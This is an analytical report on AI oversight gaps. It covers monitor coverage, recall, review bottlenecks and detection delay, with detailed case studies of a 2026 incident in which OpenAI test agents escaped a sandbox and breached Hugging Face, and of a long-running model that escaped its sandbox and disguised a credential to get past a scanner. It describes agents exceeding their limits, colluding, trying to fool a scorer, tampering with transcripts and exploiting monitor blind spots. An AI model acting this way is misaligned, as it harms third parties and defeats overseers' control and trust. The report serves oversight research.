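# Gaps between designed and deployed oversight of AI systems: what monitoring was meant to see and what it sees

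## What monitoring an AI system involves, and where information is lost

People who build or run AI systems store records of what a system did, run programs that search those records for problems, test models before release, and ask staff to approve or check a system's work. A system's *oversight infrastructure* is the set of logs, monitors, tests, alerts and review procedures that people use to observe it and step in. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, divides the company's oversight into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

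The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Partly in response, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people monitoring how a system runs and what it produces, and intervening when their judgment or a rule calls for it. This has become harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and act on other software along the way. "Action" tools, such as those for editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*.

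The designers of any oversight tool make *design assumptions*. For example, they may assume that the agent will only run inside a certain program, or that users read a warning before they click past it. When one of these assumptions fails in use, it creates a *monitoring gap*, a difference between what people meant the tool to observe and what it observes in practice. These gaps are hard to notice from the tool's own output, because a dashboard with no alerts looks the same whether nothing went wrong or the monitor never ran.

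### One action, six stages

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow set of software tests. Partway through, the agent deletes a colleague's backup files to free disk space, then finishes the job and reports success. This example is invented, but *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) lists unintentional data deletion among the problems that a live monitor at Google DeepMind helps staff deal with.

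Before anyone can restore the files, the deletion has to pass through six stages. Monitoring must cover the agent's workload. A program must record the deletion as an event. The company must keep that record in a form that a monitor or a person can read. A monitor must flag the deletion, a person must review the flag, and someone must act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, reduces much the same chain to three checks: whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harm, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly.

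A company sets the scope of monitoring by choosing which workloads, or kinds of use, to include, such as customers' chats, its staff's coding agents, training and tests. *Coverage*, the share of an AI system's activity that a given monitor examines, can differ between workloads. When customers use a model, it typically runs behind *production safeguards*, which are classifiers, system prompts and reviewing models. An *evaluation run*, a test of a model by its developer or an outside tester, may omit these safeguards, sometimes because the testers want to see what the model can do without them. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in July 2026 during cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

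Even if the workload is in scope, monitoring can catch the deletion only if it is recorded. A *log* is a stored record of events, such as prompts, outputs, tool calls or approvals, and someone has to choose which events to include. The simplest choice is to log only the agent's final message. In the invented case, the agent truthfully reports in that message that the tests now run faster, so the log would miss the deletion. The checklist for companies in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends monitoring the *trajectory*, the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and results on one task. Many failures, such as a faulty chain of reasoning, an available tool that the agent never used, or an endless loop, appear only in the trajectory.

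Full trajectories are expensive to keep and process. Srikumar and Nguyen write that the expense would become impractical for a bank whose agents sign up new clients if it logged every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents. So companies often record a *proxy measure*, which is easy to collect and stands in for what the overseers want to know. For example, whether the tests passed is a proxy for whether the agent did its job without breaking anything.

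Records can also lose value after they are captured. Several companies hold the bank's data and do not share it. A retention rule may delete a log before anyone looks at it. Or a record may survive intact but no longer reflect the system. Many monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This text helps an overseer only as long as the model keeps including what bears on its actions. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes three ways a log and the system it records can diverge: the logging software misses events, its model of the system is incomplete, or the system changes while that model stays the same.

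### Coverage, recall and false alarms

A *monitor* is a program, often itself an AI model, that examines activity and flags what looks wrong. *Recall* is the share of real problems in that activity that the monitor flags. A monitor can have high recall but low coverage, or the reverse.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks in a week, and 100 of these contain a real problem. Monitor A examines every task and flags 50 of the 100, so its coverage is 100% and its recall is 50%. Monitor B is slower and more expensive, so the company runs it on half the tasks. If 50 of the problems are in that half and B flags 45 of them, its coverage is 50% and its recall on the tasks it examines is 90%. A manager who saw only the recall figures would choose B, which catches fewer problems. B would flag only nine problems, with the same coverage and recall, if just 10 of the 100 were in the half it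 examines.

Recall is also easy to inflate, because a monitor that flags everything catches every failure. Such a monitor also produces many *false positives*, which are flags on activity that turns out to be harmless. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested monitors that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote for its own programs that play the video game Seaquest. The test used 295 failures and 1,600 episodes in which the researchers had changed nothing. After a plain request, the monitors missed 25% of the failures and raised an alarm on 0.8% of the unchanged episodes. Tripling the budget, at the highest reasoning effort, did not help (26% and 1.5%). When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm on 99.8% of the unchanged episodes. Adding an instruction to calibrate against normal play reduced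 that to 99.6%.

Such a monitor would be unusable. But even a false-positive rate of 0.8% gives reviewers a heavy load when problems are rare. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a week, 100 of them bad, a monitor with the rates from the plain request would flag 75 of the bad tasks and about 8,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flags would point to a real problem.

Companies monitor in layers, starting with the monitors that are cheapest to run. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers. The first uses light classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A more expensive AI reviewer then examines what they flag. Later layers would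 otherwise never see what the classifiers missed, so OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity they let through and sends some sensitive workloads straight to the reviewer.

A correct flag does not prove bad intent. Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over a million coding tasks, and Shah and Flynn report that most flagged events came from agents that had misread a request or were overeager to finish it.

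### From a flag to a person who can act

People review few of the transcripts that monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that staff review about 50 of them. That is about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and roughly one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories were sent for review.

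AI agents often make a first pass over the flags, so these small shares are not in themselves a fault. If that pass discards only harmless flags, the overseers lose nothing, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, examined what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their monitoring. Anthropic had given the rate at which its monitors flag staged attacks, but not the rate at which those attacks get through the later filters to a reviewer. OpenAI had reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

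Reviewers also tire. Cybersecurity teams have used automated alerts for decades, and Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the critical ones. They report that 71% of people working in security operations centres experience burnout. A flag on an AI agent can take more thought to review than a network alert. At the bank, the reviewer would have to decide whether an agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking.

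Once a reviewer has recognised a problem, someone has to act on it. Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. A reviewer who recognises the deletion but has no permission to halt the agent or restore the files has the understanding but not the control. An organisation may also leave the means it has unused. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) separate the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organisation achieves, because cost or negligence can lead a company with good tools and competent staff to go without oversight.

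*Detection delay* is the time between the start of a problem and the moment someone able to act recognises it. Srikumar and Nguyen note that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Shah and Flynn accept delayed review for low-risk actions that staff can reverse, but call for real-time blocking of any action that could be a major cyberattack. The deleted backup is hard to classify by that standard, because deleting a file looks routine but can be reversed only if another copy exists.

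### How the losses add up

Each stage receives only what the previous stage passed on, so the losses compound. The rates in this table are invented, and none looks alarming on its own.

| Stage | Share that passes | Problems left, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload in scope | 95% | 950 |
| Event captured | 98% | 931 |
| Record kept and readable | 90% | 838 |
| Monitor flags it | 70% | 587 |
| Person reviews it in time | 80% | 469 |

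About 47% of the problems reach a person who can act, and some of those people will not act. The monitor loses the most problems, 251, and is the part that companies test most often. Even a perfect monitor would raise that share only to 67%, because the other four stages together would still lose a third of the problems.

This multiplication is valid only under two conditions. First, the 95% must be the share of problems that occur in monitored workloads, whereas a coverage figure measures the share of activity. The two shares are equal only if problems are as frequent outside the monitored workloads as inside them, and a company that leaves its riskiest tests unmonitored has no reason to expect that. Second, each rate must describe what survived the earlier stages. If a company measures recall on complete test transcripts but its real logs have many gaps, 70% is too high. Companies can estimate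 such losses before anything goes wrong, for instance by planting known problems and counting how many make it through every stage.

### Does a 1% gap grow with every action?

The table follows a problem that consists of a single event. Agents take hundreds or thousands of actions on a task, and McCann argues that this makes even a very good monitor inadequate. The argument starts by distinguishing what a system can do from what its rules and monitors cover. Different teams usually set these two boundaries by different means, so they seldom match, and anything the system can do that its rules and monitors don't cover is ungoverned.

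McCann then considers a hypothetical monitor that covers 99% of the pathways through which a system can act. Each action has a 1% chance of falling outside that coverage, so the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each action has a 1% chance of escaping notice, independent of what happens to the others. This is roughly true of some losses, such as those from an overloaded logging server that might drop one event in a hundred more or less at random, but gaps in scope leave out whole blocks of actions together.

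If an AI system runs 1,000 tasks of 100 actions each and 1% of all actions go unexamined, monitoring misses 1,000 actions. If the misses are independent, about 634 of the tasks contain at least one. If the misses all come from a single unmonitored kind of workload, 10 tasks are entirely unexamined and the other 990 are fully examined. The chance that a given task contains an unexamined action is then 1%, however long the task runs.

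McCann's own example is of the second sort. A filter checks an agent's outgoing email for sensitive information, but the agent sends the data out through its web-browsing tool, which the filter does not cover, so the miss is not random. The premise is also loose, because monitoring 99% of pathways does not necessarily capture 99% of actions. An agent might use the one unmonitored pathway constantly or never.

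For an overseer, an unmonitored workload is often worse than random misses. If misses are random, an agent that needs twenty steps to steal data leaves nearly all of them in view, and a monitor has many chances to notice. If the agent takes those steps inside an unmonitored workload, the monitor sees none of them. The formula therefore overstates how many tasks a 1% gap touches and understates what the gap can hide in those tasks. McCann's distrust of a reassuring 99% is still justified, though for a different reason. The figure is of little use to anyone who does not know what the remaining 1% consists of.

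McCann proposes rebuilding systems so that every action passes through one checkpoint, which permits or refuses the action and records it in the same step. This would close the browsing loophole. McCann concedes that it would not guarantee good rules at the checkpoint, and that most existing agent software would need a new architecture. Srikumar and Nguyen respond to a similar proposal that built-in limits work only against failures someone predicted, and that monitoring is meant for the rest.

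### Four ways a gap arises

How to repair a failed stage depends on why it failed. Sometimes the tool does not run where the problem occurs. The owners of McCann's email filter, for example, need to extend it to the browsing tool, and making it better at reading email would not help. In other cases the tool runs everywhere but records the wrong thing, usually a proxy that no longer tracks what the overseers care about, so wider coverage would only produce more of the wrong data.

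A monitoring tool can also stop detecting what it was built to detect, even if nobody alters it, because its input has changed. For example, the model may write its reasoning differently after new training, or users may begin to click through a prompt that they once read. Only a new test would reveal the problem, since earlier results describe how the tool performed before the change. Finally, the tool may work as intended while nobody acts on its output. A flag may wait in a queue or reach someone without the authority to stop the agent. A more sensitive monitor can then make matters worse by lengthening the queue.

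One incident may fall under several of the four categories, and some failures do not fit easily under any of them, such as when a monitor runs in the right place and on the right record but misses a subtle problem. The eight cases that follow, from AI laboratories, a car maker and European law, will test how well this division holds.

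## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: monitors that did not run on evaluations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without authorisation, of which about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers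 and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What OpenAI monitored and what it left to the sandbox

OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour read a model's chain of thought along with its actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before the incident these monitors ran on many of the company's frontier RL runs and on "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests.

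OpenAI had ranked workloads by risk to decide where to monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that internal deployments and frontier RL runs came first because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The hacking tests used an advanced model with tools, but OpenAI believed it had closed off the network. OpenAI says it monitored many frontier RL runs before the incident, but METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found RL runs unmonitored when METR began testing the system on 21 July.

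The tests also ran without production safeguards, for a separate reason. The benchmark, ExploitGym, requires an agent to find and exploit a software vulnerability. OpenAI wants to know the most a model can do so that it can decide which safeguards the released version needs. Its production classifiers are meant to block this kind of work, so a low score with them on might show only that the classifiers had blocked the model. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that it had left them off on purpose.

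This is a good reason to remove anything that blocks or steers the model, but not a monitor that only reads the transcript, because such a monitor doesn't affect the score. OpenAI could have monitored the models' reasoning while measuring their full hacking ability, as it does now. Instead, no monitor read the reasoning of the models with the fewest restraints.

The sandbox was supposed to make up for this. A *sandbox* is an isolated virtual computer that limits what an agent can affect. OpenAI gave each test run its own sandbox, without direct internet access, and intended the agents to work separately. Agents still had to install software, so they could fetch packages from an internal OpenAI server that could itself reach the internet. OpenAI had tested and validated this arrangement, and writes that it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the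 time.

But many runs shared the package server, and they stayed isolated only as long as no agent found a flaw in it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well they find flaws in software. Like the sandbox, the decision to leave the tests unmonitored depended on no agent finding such a flaw, and when agents got past the sandbox, no monitor was checking for misaligned behaviour.

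### Eight weeks of warnings

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left the first message asking other agents for help. Agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent taking part in the message exchange and some instances of forbidden internet access.

The first alert came on 27 June, when a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were exchanging messages and using the package server to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

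A week later, late on 4 July, the package server failed under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, and this time responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had given the agents control, and rebuilt the server. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

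OpenAI's technical report records no alert between then and 19 July. The whole attack on Hugging Face falls in that gap.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its detection system uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in security data, and several signals taken together revealed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder had spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company also changed its alerting so that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts had been slower to reach anyone that weekend.

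Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had also gone to the police before it knew, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials linked to the package server. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the cybersecurity monitoring tool's own sensors.

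On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

In that first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's tools raised no alarm about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

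### How long detection took

The delay depends on which problem it is counted from, so the table gives it from four starting points to 17:37 on 19 July, when OpenAI's responders began to stop the tests. All times are in UTC.

| Starting point | Time until responders began stopping the tests |
|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through the package server, 26 May, 18:24 | 54 days |
| Agents regain internet access after the rebuild, 8 July, 00:06 | 11 days 18 hours |
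| First confirmed leak of Hugging Face's secrets, 11 July, 04:38 | 8 days 13 hours |
| Alert about unusual use of credentials, 19 July, 12:03 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI did not learn until 20 July, nine days after the first confirmed leak, that its agents might be responsible. Hugging Face had shut the intruder out about two and a half days after the leak.

The figure of 54 days is a fair measure of detection time only if nobody able to act recognised the problem earlier. The team in late May saw something within days of its start, and perhaps within hours. The responders on 27 June knew which test was causing the trouble about a day after agents first took administrator control of the package server. If those responders had the authority to stop the run, detection took about a day, and OpenAI then had the information for 22 days, a period that a better alarm would not have shortened.

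### Most of the evidence was on file

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the main message exchange with some 1.2 million entries. They judged that only a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. Some of it was lost when an agent's computer reset and erased its recent history. OpenAI has since added sensors on the machines that run the agents and set a common standard for monitoring them, so its records at that level were probably patchier. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

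Hugging Face also had logs, which recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It used AI agents to analyze them in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because an investigator who submits real attack commands looks much like an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

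Logs of actions alone left the motive uncertain, however. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded more narrowly that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, and were less focused on stealing answers. Many had already worked out how to generate the answers but expected the scorer to also check how they had got them, a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

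The evidence sat in storage at OpenAI because no monitor was running on it and people could not read it all. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in computing credits in six days and still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

A narrower search might have worked. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from that group. Agents were also more likely to join the exchange the longer OpenAI let them reason. Monitoring only long attempts at unsolved tasks would have covered much of the problematic behavior while checking a small part of the testing. The unsolved tasks were identifiable before July, but their importance became clear only after the incident.

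People at OpenAI looked at the evidence three times. The team in late May saw the two central facts, the messages and the internet access, and the responders in June also saw the messages. But OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July were not aware of the message exchange or its significance. They responded to the server break-in by repairing the server, which blocked one flaw but did not address the agents' tendency to look for flaws. Within a day or so of the tests resuming, agents had found another.

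OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. One plausible explanation is that the staff traced the alert to a hacking test and took it for normal behaviour, since an agent in such a test might be expected to scan a network. OpenAI acknowledges that the behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Interpreting the signals required knowledge of both model behaviour and network security, but different teams had each kind.

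### Would the present monitors have paged anyone in time?

On 26 August OpenAI wrote that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. On 29 October it gave more detail after testing its newer monitors on the recorded behaviour. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

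These intervals do not quite match the earliest events in OpenAI's own timeline. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, and an alert half an hour later would have come 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. OpenAI may be counting from a later exit, on the night of 9 July, which its technical report also describes. Hugging Face's timeline begins with a first action at 02:28 on 9 July. The earliest possible alert would have come about 26 hours before that action, but an alert on the night of 9 July would have come after it. A first action is not yet a breach, though, and if the breach began on 11 July, even the later alert would have given responders more than a day.

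It is unclear how far the result depends on hindsight. OpenAI writes that for its reviews of past training and test runs it "specifically improved" its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It has not said whether the monitors in the August claim share those improvements. By late August the company had spent five weeks studying the incident, so it had very likely applied some of what it learned to them. A monitor tuned on one event will tend to do better on that event than on the next. The claim is therefore good evidence that OpenAI would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that the monitors it already had in early July would have caught the incident if they had been switched on for the hacking tests.

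A mediocre monitor might have been enough, because so many agents were involved. More than 50 had joined the message exchange within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of their transcripts, and those chances were independent, the probability of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. At 5% it would still be 92%. The independence assumption is weak, because many of the agents ran on the same model, pursued similar goals and read one another's messages. A monitor that failed to recognise the behaviour in one transcript could easily have failed in all of them. Hindsight helps most with this problem, because the builders of a monitor now know what the behaviour looks like.

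The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which made it easier to recognize. One agent that refused to take part called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". But training that grades a model's reasoning, even by accident, can make the model less frank. The early messages were less blatant than the later ones. Most messages on the first evening were questions and requests for help, and to recognize a violation, a monitor would have had to know that this test forbade agents to talk to one another.

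The replay also does not show how often the same monitors would raise an alarm over harmless hacking tests, which matters because responders had already dismissed a correct alert in June. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. Diario TI notes that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

The best support comes from an unstaged event in September, when a model in training found a way to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused frontier RL to strengthen its containment. The monitors had been improved to catch this type of escape, and one success is not enough to estimate how many others they miss. But this was a live detection of a new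 escape, far faster than anything in July.

The evidence makes it likely that the current monitors would have paged someone before the breach. It is less certain that the page would have prevented the breach. OpenAI believes that its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents, but on 27 June responders also had time and an accurate idea of which test was responsible, and they left it running.

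### The safeguards that customers already had

OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its released products at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is partly true by definition, because OpenAI's classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, leaving no proper hacking test for agents to escape from.

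Two other results are more useful to the company because they concern safeguards that it might leave on during a test. The first concerns auto-review, a Codex option in which a second model reviews an agent's requests to take actions that need extra permissions. The system then asks the user or blocks the action. OpenAI ran auto-review over a set of transcripts from the incident, and in each one it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In a test with no user to ask, the system would have to block those actions itself.

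OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a production product's system prompt and *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools) instead of the short, generic instructions that OpenAI normally gives research models under test. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its technical report attributes the drop to the Codex harness in one passage and the ChatGPT harness in another.

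This suggests that much of the behaviour came from how OpenAI set up the test. The production system prompt in Codex encourages a model to stay within bounds, and the research models had no comparable instruction. If the prompt leaves a model's hacking score unchanged, testers have little reason to omit it. OpenAI has not reported whether the prompt changes scores.

A hundredfold drop would still leave some attacks when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. Seven might have been too few to start the attack, because the agents drew one another in, or one persistent agent might have been enough. Of the 533 agents that had been in the message exchange for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. OpenAI's evaluation measured how often agents misbehaved,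 but the incident also depended on what happened once misbehaving agents could find each other.

### Wider coverage and a half-hour limit

OpenAI's main change was to base monitoring coverage on a model's capability. The rules it announced in August require monitoring for any RL training or evaluation that uses tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, a stronger model then in development, came under a stricter rule from 7 August, when OpenAI determined that it might have critical hacking abilities. Coverage had grown further by late October.

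| Announced | Models | What OpenAI monitors |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol or more capable | All RL training and evaluations that use tools |
| August 2026 | Astra | Also all other use with tools |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra or more capable | Every RL run, every evaluation and every setting with tools |
| October 2026 | More capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most workloads |
| October 2026 | Models in OpenAI's internal use of Codex | All traffic |

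The August rule would have covered both models in the July incident, since Sol was the threshold and the research model was comparable to it in scale. Staff no longer have to judge whether a given test is risky enough to monitor, which was the judgement that went wrong, but they do have to judge how capable a new model is before they have finished testing it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools, and had concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

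OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring on this scale added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. If the monitored work made up half of a company's inference, its total inference compute would rise by about 10%. This overhead helps explain why a company would monitor its riskiest workloads first, which makes it very important to rank them correctly.

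Under the second change, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, responders confirmed that the activity was real but judged that it could continue, which the new rule would not allow for an alert at the highest level. The alert of 27 June might not have reached that level, however, because network scanning during a hacking test might also look routine to an automated reviewer.

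The rule also still depends on people to stop the tests. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop them. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all tests of a given type at once, and others that would end a test automatically if the people paged do not respond. It is also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. These rules address the failure of late May more directly than any monitor could.

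Outsiders have examined only OpenAI's older monitoring system, as it stood on or before 21 July. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company between 21 July and 11 August to look for weaknesses in it. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch monitoring off for new agents.

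According to CNA, the researchers also estimated that between 75% and 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model could be monitored. Even with deep access, they could not determine the share more precisely. OpenAI told METR that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified the patches.

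## Long-running agents inside OpenAI: behaviour that earlier tests had not shown

OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the agents that caused the Hugging Face incident. Earlier in 2026, the company had problems with a model that it was monitoring. In that case, the weak points were the tests OpenAI ran before staff used the model and the controls that judged its actions one at a time.

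OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not shown. OpenAI withdrew it, rebuilt the safeguards and restored limited access several weeks before publication. The company gives no date for the withdrawal.

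### Tests made for models that gave up

OpenAI does not list the tests it ran before giving staff the model. It says only that evaluations designed for models that do shorter tasks may miss what a persistent model does. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox.

A model may stay inside its sandbox during a test because it respects the limit or because it lacks the stamina to find a way out, and it is hard to tell which from the result. OpenAI's wording suggests that its tests may have confused the two. It writes that earlier models, given one of the same tasks, "did not manage to find vulnerabilities", which implies that they looked. Mowshowitz, in a separate post on the withdrawal, argues that something has already gone wrong if a model searches for a way out, even if it finds none. If the earlier models did search, the tendency to do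 so predates the new model, and the tests recorded only that the searches failed.

OpenAI describes two incidents in detail. One happened during an internal evaluation of research skill that used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training schedule. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub.

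OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the discovery in it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. Little harm came of this.

In another task, the model could see that other systems had solved its problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner that looks for login credentials blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. It stated this purpose in its reasoning and to the user. OpenAI does not say whether the model obtained the solutions.

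OpenAI also does not say who or what noticed either incident, beyond crediting "limited, monitored" use. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in some long-running sessions. But whatever monitoring was in place did not intervene before the submission went out or before the model disguised the credential.

Both incidents were also easy to notice, because one left a public page and in the other the model announced what it was doing. Mowshowitz observes that models have mostly escaped their sandboxes to report that a task is finished, which is how people find out. A model that escaped for another reason and did not report it might never appear in a report like this one.

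### Judging an action and judging a session

Many safety controls for AI assistants check each action separately. They block forbidden actions, ask the user about sensitive ones and allow the rest. OpenAI stopped relying on this method alone mainly because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would never have approved.

The model disguised the credential by rearranging its text, which broke no rule, and the resulting request looked ordinary because it contained nothing the scanner recognised. The purpose of these steps becomes clear only to someone who reads the blocked request, the model's explanation and the later steps together. Checking whether each action was permitted had served as a proxy for checking whether the user would accept the result.

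OpenAI also points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that over a long session it can learn the blind spots of an approval system. By our own calculation, not OpenAI's, if a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a model that tries 14 times has about a 51% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that sees what the filter blocks can change its approach, so it may need fewer.

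In the ExploitGym tests, too, agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. That finding is about the models, but it is reasonable to infer that monitors have the same difficulty. A monitor that reads only the last fifty actions cannot know that the user said six hours earlier to post results only to Slack. Agents also summarise their earlier work when they run short of room in the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If the summary omits a restriction, the agent may miss it, and so may a monitor that sees only the recent text.

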